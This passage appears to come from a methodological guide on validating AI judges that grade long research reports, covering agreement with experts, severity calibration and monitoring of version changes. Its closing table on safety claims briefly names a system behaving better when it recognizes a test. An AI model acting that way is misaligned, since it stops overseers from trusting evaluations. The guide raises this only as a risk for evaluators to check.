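The right adjustment for length also depends on the dimension. Comprehensiveness should usually rise with relevant length, while extra words often make a report less readable. Adjusting only the total score would hide this difference, so a team should estimate the slope of score against length separately for each dimension. A team that controls the task can avoid much of the problem by giving every agent the same word limit, but the scores will then not measure how well agents choose a length.

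## Comparing the judge with human experts

The tests described so far can show that a judge's scores are steady, but not that they match a specialist's opinion of the report. To find that out, people have to score the same reports, and their scores contain errors too. A team therefore has to measure its experts as well as its judge:

- Choose experts who know the reports' subjects and whose opinion the judge should predict.
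- Train them on practice reports until they apply the rubric similarly.
- Have at least two of them score every report on each dimension, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's.
- Estimate the reliability of the experts' scores for each dimension, with the same kind of G-study as for judges.
- Compare the judge with the experts' average on each dimension, and publish the experts' reliability beside the result.

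Expert time is the main constraint. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports, that specialists needed an average of 1.5 hours to evaluate one report. At that pace, scoring each of 72 reports twice would take 216 hours. Even with that many reports, a correlation of 0.70 between the judge and the experts would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.80.

Cheaper human scores may measure a narrower kind of quality. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for human scores on the 640 reports in RealDeepResearch, one of the collections in LongJudgeBench. With two annotators per report, that is less than $1.80 per evaluation, which pays for little time to read a text of nearly 10,000 tokens. The guidelines asked annotators to assess structure, presentation and bias, but not to check the facts exhaustively, so comparing a judge with these annotators can't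 show whether the judge's scores reflect the soundness of the research.

### How far trained graders agree

Experts without a shared rubric can disagree badly. In 1961, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the Educational Testing Service had 53 readers from several professions grade 300 student essays on a nine-point scale without a rubric. The readers gave 94% of the essays at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

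Training and a rubric make human raters much more reliable. In the Chinese exam that Song and colleagues studied, one trained rater's score had a reliability of at least 0.71 for comparing texts written for the same task. Raters have more to disagree about in research reports. For RealDeepResearch, the average of two annotators' scores had a reliability of 0.76, which implies about 0.61 for one annotator.

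In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, also of the Educational Testing Service, proposed benchmarks for automated essay scoring. They asked for a quadratic weighted kappa and a correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores. Agreement between machine and human should also be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. As a check on severity, the average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

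The first benchmark is not especially strict, since two sets of scores that correlate at 0.70 share about half their variance. But a judge may be unable to meet it when experts disagree. If two experts' scores correlate at only 0.60, a judge whose scores correlate with each expert's at 0.55 meets the second benchmark but not the first. In that case, finding better experts might help more than improving the judge.

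### Correcting for unreliable experts

Random error in the experts' scores limits how closely any judge can match them. The highest correlation a judge can reach is the square root of the experts' reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by that ceiling estimates how well the judge would match an average over unlimited experts of the same kind:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of the experts' average)

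This is half of Spearman's correction from the section on halo. It doesn't correct for the judge's own random error, because the scores people use will contain that error.

If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.60, the average of k experts' scores has a reliability of 0.60k / (1 + 0.60(k − 1)). The last column of the table shows the correlation a team would observe for a judge whose corrected correlation is 0.75.

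| Experts per report | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The same judge would miss Williamson's benchmark of 0.70 when compared with two experts and just reach it with five. A team with two experts should divide 0.65 by 0.87, the ceiling for two experts, which gives 0.75. Dividing by 0.77, the ceiling for one expert, is an easy mistake that would raise the result to 0.84.

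The corrected correlation is also less certain than it looks, because the experts' reliability is an estimate. It should appear alongside the observed correlation.

### Why the correction cannot repair a badly chosen panel

Reliability shows only that the members of a panel agree with one another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries on four dimensions. One panel had three experts and the other had five crowdworkers. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B. Dividing its correlations by the ceilings that Narayanan reports gives these corrected values:

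| Dimension | With experts | Corrected | With crowdworkers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The correction hardly changes the crowdworkers' column, because their average was reliable (about 0.83 on every dimension). One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63. The crowdworkers were consistent with each other but measured something different from the experts. The experts' ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.01 to 0.07, no better than the judge's did.

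A stronger judge didn't improve agreement with crowdworkers much either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one with 64 times as many parameters, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

Narayanan proposes checking a panel before there are any judge scores by calculating how much of the variance in its ratings depends on which system wrote the text. That share was 18% to 34% for the experts. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce, although 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings depended on the news article. A panel like that is useless for comparing systems. A panel that passes the check could still be wrong, because raters who reward only length could also separate the systems.

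Unlike the other panel, the experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Some of that rise may come from experts noticing real oversights. But once they have seen each other's scores, their errors are no longer independent, and a reliability coefficient computed afterward will be too high. A team that wants its experts to discuss disagreements should estimate reliability from scores saved before the discussion.

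These summaries were short, and the judges are old models. But the same failure could easily occur with research reports, because a panel of careful generalists might agree closely on which reports are well organized without knowing which are correct.

### How accurately judges rank long texts

LongJudgeBench contains 1,944 grading tasks on texts that average more than 9,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning as two. They ran each judge with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert-written report, and with both the rubric and the reference material. For most datasets, accuracy is the share of text pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the human reference.

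The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, averaged 0.674. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and setting exceeded 0.60. The next table averages the results over the eight judges, leaving out creative writing, which had no reference material.

| Texts and quality judged | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports, overall | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
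| RealDeepResearch reports, overall | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chains of reasoning, correctness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The best average accuracy, 0.674, is a poor guide to how accurately a judge grades research reports. Reference material raised average accuracy by about six points across these datasets, but roughly three-quarters of that gain came from the chains of reasoning, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to check for a match. On research reports, a rubric helped more than a reference did.

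The surveys and medical reviews are more informative about single dimensions. On the surveys, a rubric brought the judges' rankings closer to the experts' for structure but moved them further away for content. GPT-5.2 did especially badly on content, where its rankings had a Spearman correlation with the experts' of −0.07 under a plain prompt and −0.34 with a rubric, so with the rubric it tended to prefer surveys that the experts ranked lower. The judges were close to guessing on insight in the medical reviews, where eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology had compared each pair.

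The rank correlations for the RealDeepResearch reports were all positive, from 0.18 to 0.38. The judges look worse than guessing on pairwise comparisons because a pair counts as an error when a judge gives both reports the same score and the annotators didn't. Any report that a judge refuses to score also counts as an error. The correlations are still low, even allowing for the annotators' reliability of 0.76, which limits them to about 0.87.

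The electric-field report described earlier shows how such errors can arise. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87. General leniency may explain part of the gap, but a judge that also gives credit for background material will rank reports that contain it too high.

### Finer rubrics and expert guidance

More detailed criteria alone do not bring a judge's scores closer to those of experts. Han and colleagues had two specialists score each of 45 reports from 1 to 5 overall, with three reports for each of 15 tasks. Five models then graded the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. Pairwise agreement is the share of report pairs within a task that the judge's scores and the experts' average scores rank the same way. The last column shows how well the five judges agreed with one another.

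| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Five dimensions | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Rubric items and expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| One expert with the other | 0.81 | 0.79 | – |

The fall from 0.66 to 0.64 is too small to interpret. Han and colleagues calculated a correlation for each of the 15 tasks from only three reports, then averaged the 15 correlations. If the scores were unrelated, this average would have a standard error of 0.18. The standard error is smaller when the scores are related, but still too large for a difference of 0.02 to be meaningful.

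The improvement from expert guidance is more believable because pairwise agreement and agreement among the judges rose along with the correlation. But the eight-point rise in pairwise agreement amounts to fewer than four of the 45 pairs for a typical judge.

The guidance lists what an adequate report on the task must contain. For a report on value iteration, an algorithm for planning under uncertainty, one item requires a proof that each step brings the estimates closer together, and another requires a case in which the algorithm fails to converge at the expected rate. A model may not look for these things unprompted, but it can check for them once an expert has written them down. Because one specialist drafts the list and another reviews it, the method is better suited to a benchmark that reuses its tasks than to a team with a new question every day.

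The specialists gave only one overall score, so their ratings cannot show whether the judges' separate scores for analysis, structure or style are right.

### Marking criteria at two or three levels

Judges agree with people more often when a criterion can only be satisfied or not satisfied than when it can also be partially satisfied. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports, using 2,593 criteria. It measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

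Much of this gain is automatic, because Sharma and colleagues counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" rather than having the judges grade the reports again with two levels. Suppose a judge and an expert disagree on 25 of 100 criteria, and 15 of those disagreements are between "partially" and "not". Merging the two levels raises agreement from 75% to 90%.

*DRBench Pro* found the same pattern on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports, again by merging the lower two levels.

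| Judge | Macro-F1, two levels | Macro-F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the second-best judge with two levels and the worst with three, so a team should decide how many levels to use before choosing a judge. Neither study shows that two-level marking gives better scores for whole reports. A partly developed argument is worth more than a missing one, and merging the levels discards that difference. To find out which marking works better, a team would need to calculate each report's total both ways and see which total comes closer to experts' overall ratings.

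Gemini 2.5 Pro was also used in Sharma and colleagues' study, where it reached only 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels. The criteria probably explain part of the difference. DRBench Pro checks whether a report covers a particular relationship between two topics, while many of Sharma and colleagues' criteria concern unstated requirements or how well the report combines its sources. The human labels may also contribute. DRBench Pro describes its labels as "human-reviewed", and reviewers who start from existing verdicts usually disagree with them less often than people who mark from scratch. Sharma and colleagues' annotators had strong technical backgrounds but were not specialists in each report's subject.

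The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. In Sharma and colleagues' study, adding short examples to each criterion raised two-level agreement by one to three points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points.

A judge's verdicts on individual criteria can be accurate and still combine into an overall score that agrees poorly with experts. On the 72 reports that experts rated for *DRBench Pro*, the share of criteria that each report satisfied had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. A formula that also accounts for how the satisfied criteria relate to one another reached 0.83 with the same verdicts. A team that chooses a formula for its agreement with experts should confirm the result on new reports, because the best of several formulas will seem to agree more closely on the reports used to choose it than it really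 does.

### Comparisons that flatter the judge

Some teams show people the judge's score and ask whether it looks reasonable, instead of having them score the report independently. This is faster, but the approval rate can be very high even when the judge's scores contain no information about which reports are better. Suppose experts' own scores would average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and they accept any score within two points of their own. If a judge gave every report a 7, experts would approve its scores about 95% of the time.

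Real approval rates could be even higher, because people adjust their opinions toward a score they have just seen. Experts on the panel in Narayanan's data agreed much more after seeing one another's scores. Asking experts whether they approve of the judge's scores can catch absurd ones, but the approval rate shouldn't be reported as agreement with experts.

Counting only the easy cases has a similar effect. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, with a panel of three models on 4,052 yes-or-no verdicts about financial reports. The two panels gave the same verdict in 98.67% of the 2,867 cases where all three analysts agreed with each other and all three models did too. Across all the cases, the majority verdicts matched 90.4% of the time, and an individual analyst matched an individual model 84.8% of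 the time.

Percent agreement can also be high when most of it would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of short answer pairs in MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51. For every other judge, the two measures differed by at least 35 points.

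Chance is probably not the whole explanation. Random agreement would have to be 69% to explain Gemini's gap, which is implausible if, as the paper describes, first answer, second answer and tie are about equally common. The percentage also leaves out pairs that people called ties, and judges may handle those badly. Either way, a team should report kappa alongside the percentage and include ties in both.

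### Judges that match experts as well as experts match each other

In Luan and colleagues' study, models agreed with analysts slightly more than analysts agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.62. The comparison is fair because both averages measure agreement between two individual graders.

The underlying agreement rates imply that an analyst was right about 89% of the time and a model about 94%, but only if every verdict had one correct answer and all errors were independent, and neither assumption is safe. Two analysts may disagree because a criterion is open to interpretation, and a model that always chooses the more common interpretation will agree with most analysts without being more correct. Language models also wrote the criteria, based on reports that AI products had produced, which may have made the criteria easier for models to apply. The result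 supports using these models to mark specific yes-or-no criteria in financial reports, but it is much weaker support for letting them score insight from 0 to 10.

Other apparent ties between judges and experts come from an unequal comparison. In the worked example above, two experts correlate with each other at 0.60, while the judge correlates with their average at 0.65. The judge's figure is higher only because an average of two experts contains less error than a single expert's score. With the average of unlimited experts, one expert would correlate at 0.77 and the judge at 0.75.

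DEER and LongJudgeBench compare judges with the average of several experts but compare experts with one another, which favors the judges because an average has less error than a single expert. In DEER's pairwise figures, judges with guidance reached 0.84 against the average of two experts, and the experts reached 0.79 against each other. On the DeepResearch Bench reports in LongJudgeBench, judges with a rubric matched the average of three experts on 71% of pairs, and the experts matched one another on 68%. If the experts' errors were independent, 68% would mean that each expert ordered a pair correctly about 80% of the time and would match the majority of three other experts about 74% of the time. By that estimate, these judges are slightly worse than an expert.

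To compare the judge with human experts fairly, a team can leave out one expert at a time and measure how well that expert and the judge each match the average of the other experts' scores. With only two experts, this means comparing the judge with each expert separately.

Agreement between strong models cannot replace a comparison with human experts. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to score research proposals, which are much shorter than research reports. When GPT-6 Astra had also generated the proposals, both judges ranked the same system first out of 11 for importance. For soundness, however, GPT-6 Astra scored the ResearchAgent system higher (4.01 against 3.93 out of 5), while Claude Opus 5.5 scored the InsightPro system higher (3.65 against 3.48). Only people who can assess the proposals' reasoning could determine which judge was right.

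### Results from older models

Most of the evidence on long reports comes from judges that their makers have since replaced. Han and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was also the most accurate judge in DRBench Pro. LongJudgeBench includes GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o-mini. Luan and colleagues used a more recent panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have newer successors in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

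Newer judges may well do better, since agreement with experts generally rose with model size in Narayanan's test, but a team can't assume they will. In all four LongJudgeBench settings, GPT-5.2 had a lower average accuracy than the small open-weight model Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

Expert scores can be reused to test new judges. Once a team has paid for 216 hours of specialists' time, it can compare a new model with the same scores by having the model grade 72 reports, which costs about $9 at 13 cents each.

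## Correcting severity and detecting version changes

Two judges can rank reports almost identically and still disagree about which ones pass. The two judges in *RubricAtlas* are 8 points apart, so with a pass mark of 60, a report that gets 64 from the first judge would typically get 56 from the second and fail. In *FinReasoning*, a benchmark for financial analysis, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that two judges differed in severity even though their scores correlated at 0.94. The paper therefore uses the scores mainly to rank models, not to measure absolute quality.

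### Similar correlations, different severity

In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B graded the essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 189 points below it. The 219-point gap, on a 1,000-point scale, is more than one full scoring step on each of the five competencies. Yet the two judges correlated about equally with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), and the correlations for all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

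The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. The websites' standards therefore affect whether a judge counts as too severe, but they don't affect the 219-point gap between judges.

On four sets of English essays, the most lenient and most severe of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much when measured by standard deviation. But human raters aren't always so close. Eckes found in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* that raters of a German language exam differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent.

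A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. Judging from the rank correlations reported earlier, paraphrasing the rubric reversed the severity order of about 3 of 55 pairs of judges in Portuguese and about 12 of 55 in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores shifted some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A team should therefore measure severity for each judge configuration, and again when the rubric changes.

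Correcting severity did not clearly change which judges agreed best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by their agreement with people (quadratic weighted kappa) before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed real effects smaller than that threshold.

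### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Essay programs often use many-facet Rasch measurement to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. The psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out the method in 1989. For a report graded on several dimensions, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives a score of k, θ is the report's quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

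Suppose a report has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.3, and the step from 7 to 8 has a difficulty of 0.2. For a judge with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 1.0, so an 8 is e¹ = 2.7 times as likely as a 7. For a judge with a severity of 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.5, so an 8 is 0.6 times as likely as a 7. The software estimates all these quantities together from the scores. As the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) explains, the estimates of quality do not depend on which raters scored the work, as long as the data fit the model.

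Fit statistics test that condition. Infit, the most common one, divides the sum of the squared differences between a judge's actual and expected scores by the sum that the model predicts. A value of 1 is ideal. At 1.5, the judge's scores vary 50% more than predicted, which suggests erratic scoring. A value well below 1 means that the scores are too predictable, for example because the judge gives nearly the same score on every dimension.

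Sunkavalli's infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, a sign that the five competency scores from one call depend on one another. The statistical model assumes these scores are independent, so Sunkavalli used it only descriptively and checked the severity results against simple averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

The step difficulties show whether a judge uses every level of the scale as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments with ten questions about hate speech. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the steps were out of order, so some answer levels were not the most likely choice for any comment. This problem was not visible in the agreement statistics, as Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758. A team that finds the same problem in a 0-to-10 rubric could merge some levels.

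Severity also differed between questions. In 30 of 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly more or less severe than its overall severity predicted. A team that reports scores for both insight and readability should therefore correct each one separately.

Correcting severity leaves other disagreements in place. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to 17 small open-weight judges and, separately, to people who had rated the same news summaries. They called a summary hard to judge on a dimension if its scores stayed unusually far from the model's predictions. For consistency with the source article, 75% of summaries were hard for the model judges and 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

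These differences can arise even when every judge scores correctly, because the model gives each summary a single quality value for all dimensions. A coherent summary with false statements will therefore fit badly, as would an insightful report that is hard to read. This is a reason to fit the model to each dimension separately.

### When to use it instead of a G-study

A G-study is better for planning how many ratings to collect, while many-facet Rasch measurement is better for correcting individual scores and identifying unusual judges. Rasch measurement is especially useful when each report has different raters, a design that *Does Sparseness Matter?* describes as prevalent in performance assessment. For example, if each expert can read only a few reports, the model can still separate the experts' severity from the reports' quality, provided the experts have some reports in common, directly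 or through other experts.

When every judge scores every report, simple averages usually measure severity well enough. The basic Rasch model, unlike the model Choi and colleagues used, assumes that all judges distinguish good reports from bad ones equally well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models also assume that severity stays the same throughout the scoring. So if the provider updates a judge halfway through, the team should enter the two versions as separate judges.

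### Calibrating with an anchor set

A team can put a judge's scores on the experts' scale by comparing the judge's and experts' scores on an anchor set, then applying the resulting correction to new reports. Suppose the judge's scores on the anchor set average 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the experts' scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the judge gives a new report 8.5.

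- A mean offset subtracts the average difference of 1.5, which gives 7.0.
- Linear equating also matches the spread, which gives 6.5 + (1.0/0.5) × (8.5 − 8.0) = 7.5.
- Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If 8.5 is higher than 84% of the judge's scores, the corrected score is the one that is higher than 84% of the experts' scores.

Sunkavalli tested all three on essays outside the anchor set. The errors in the table are root mean square errors, averaged over the judges.

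| Method | Anchor essays | Error on new essays (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have been more accurate than using the uncorrected judges. Even after correction, the judges were only modestly more accurate than this baseline.

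More anchors cannot help much, because an offset doesn't remove a judge's disagreement with people about particular essays. If that disagreement has a standard deviation of s, the error with n anchors is s√(1 + 1/n). Setting s to 159 reproduces all three mean-offset results in the table, so even unlimited anchors would leave an error of about 159 points.

Applying a pass mark requires more anchors than these figures suggest, because an error in the offset shifts every essay's score in the same direction. The offset has a standard error of 159/√10 = 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 points with 100.

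Sunkavalli attributes the larger error of equipercentile equating to overfitting, but the judges' correlation with the human scores averaged only about 0.52. With that correlation, any method that reproduces the spread of the human scores has an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)) = 176 points, however many anchors it uses. Linear equating had an error of 154 points, which is what a regression line would give, 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), so Sunkavalli probably fitted a regression instead of matching standard deviations.

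Regression has the smallest average error because it pulls uncertain scores toward the mean, so it is the better choice for estimating one report's score. But pulling scores toward the mean also leaves too few reports with very high or very low scores, so equating is better when the share of reports that pass should match the share that experts pass.

### Errors at the pass mark

Sunkavalli also applied a pass mark of 600 to the scores of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges.

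| Correction, 100 anchors | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile equating | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should make pass or fail decisions alone, even after calibration. The table alone doesn't prove this for the other judges, because Nova Lite had the lowest correlation with the human scores. Some of the 26% also comes from errors in the human scores. A separate test on English essays used a second trained rater as the standard. Uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

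### Scale compression

A single offset corrects a judge's scores only if the judge is equally severe with weak and strong reports. Under scale compression, a judge scores weak reports too high and strong ones too low. Suppose experts give three reports 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 6, 6.5 and 7. The judge's average is half a point too high, but subtracting 0.5 gives 5.5, 6 and 6.5. With a pass mark of 7, the best report now fails even though the experts gave it an 8.

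Linear equating would recover the experts' scores exactly in this example, but it would also multiply any random error in the judge's scores by four. It would not work if the judge compressed only the top of the scale.

On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than the human raters did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Some essays are in the top fifth because a human rater happened to be generous, so even a perfect judge would score them lower than that rater did.

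To remove the artifact, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they showed no compression on the third and the reverse pattern on the fourth. A team should therefore check its own judge by comparing the judge's average gap from the experts on weak, middling and strong reports. If two experts score each report, the team can avoid the same artifact by grouping the reports by one expert's scores and measuring the gap from the other's.

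### What happens when the judge's version changes

A new version of a judge can be more severe or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli measured five such changes on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

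If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second would have appeared 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average and kept it within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. The shifts could have come from the models or the hosting platform, which the study couldn't separate. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

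A newer version isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models and found no significant gain in any of nine tests.

An average shift can also hide more serious changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score up to 300 machine-learning research proposals, and found three kinds of change:

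- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations, and it was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike.
- Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations more severe than Gemma 3 on average. But it was 0.80 more severe with weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient with strong ones, so no single offset could correct it.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so a team that read only the justifications would not have noticed.

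If the judge's severity has shifted, a team can recalibrate. If the new version ranks the reports differently, the team has to keep the old version or rescore the old reports with the new one. If the judge no longer distinguishes between reports, the team should not use it with that prompt.

The effect of a version change on rankings is easy to overestimate, because rerunning the same version also changes some rankings. The switch to Qwen 3.6 replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but only 12 percentage points of that exceeded rerun variation. For Gemma, the switch replaced 39%, and 35 points of that exceeded rerun variation.

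The measured change in severity also depends on the choice of anchors. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations more severe than GPT-5.4 on 48 anchors but 0.73 more severe on the full set. The two versions put 33% of the full set on different sides of the cutoff, and calibrating on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

### How many reports to monitor

Sunkavalli's monitor scores the same essays with both versions of the judge and tests whether the average change differs from zero. With 20 essays, each scored three times per version, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. The test needs no human scores, so a team can monitor with many more reports than experts could grade.

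A team needs about 7.85 × (standard deviation of the change / shift)² reports for an 80% chance of detecting a shift. If the change in insight score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across reports, detecting a 0.5-point shift takes about 20 reports and a 0.3-point shift about 56. Scoring 56 reports three times costs about $22 at 13 cents per scoring.

A team that monitors an agent over time also has to determine whether a drop in scores comes from a worse agent or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) does this by adding old texts, which have fixed human scores, to the stream of new ones. The old texts don't change, so if the judge's scores for them do, the judge must have changed.

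Li's method needed many anchors to detect a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 7% of the scale. With 50 anchors and one anchor scored for every 20 new texts, it detected the change in 7% of simulated streams. With 200 anchors and one scored for every five new texts, it detected the change in 100% of streams of chatbot answers and 83% of streams of summaries. Sunkavalli's monitor needs fewer texts partly because it compares two scores for the same text, which removes variation between texts.

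Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Even 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Using a threshold of 0.4% for each monthly test keeps the yearly risk at about 5%, but requires more reports to detect the same shift.

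### A monitoring routine for long reports

No published study appears to have tested a complete monitoring routine on long research reports. The steps below combine methods used on essays and other short texts. At the pace Han and colleagues measured, two experts would need 90 hours to score 30 anchor reports.

| Step | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and record the full judge configuration. | General good practice, not an experimental result |
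| Have experts score at least 30 reports, from weak to strong, and calibrate each dimension. Use closer to 100 if there is a pass mark. | Essays only, using total scores |
| Store the judge's scores for a larger set of reports without expert scores. | Essays only |
| Score that set again on a schedule and before any version change, and compare the scores report by report. | Essays only |
| Check whether the new scores cluster on one value, then whether the order has changed by more than a rerun would change it, and only then whether the average has moved. | Research proposals, with thresholds chosen after seeing some of the data |
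| Reject the new version, rescore the old reports or recalibrate, depending on the result. | Partly tested on research proposals |
| Add new expert-scored reports when the topics or agents change, because an unchanged judge can agree less well with people on new material, as *PromptOps* (2026) warns. | Chatbots and assistants, not long reports |

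## Using the scores as evidence for a safety claim

A team may want to use a calibrated judge's scores to support a claim such as "this system's reports do not give dangerous help". The claim covers every report the system will write for its users, but the judge has graded only a sample of test reports. The educational-testing specialist Michael Kane proposed writing out the steps that lead from a score to a claim, so that critics can challenge each step separately.

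### Four steps from a score to a claim

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge flags reports that give dangerous help and passes the others | The judge's error rates on reports with expert verdicts, including dangerous ones | The judge misses many dangerous reports or applies a different definition of danger |
| Generalization | Another sample of test reports, graded under other acceptable conditions, would give much the same result | A G-study, and enough reports to detect rare failures | The result changes with the judge, or the sample is too small |
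| Extrapolation | The system behaves with real users as it does in the test | A comparison of test requests with real ones, and monitoring after release | Real requests differ from test requests, or the system behaves better when it recognizes a test |
| Decision | The remaining risk is low enough to release the system | An acceptable failure rate, set before the scoring | The upper limit of the estimated failure rate is higher than the acceptable rate |

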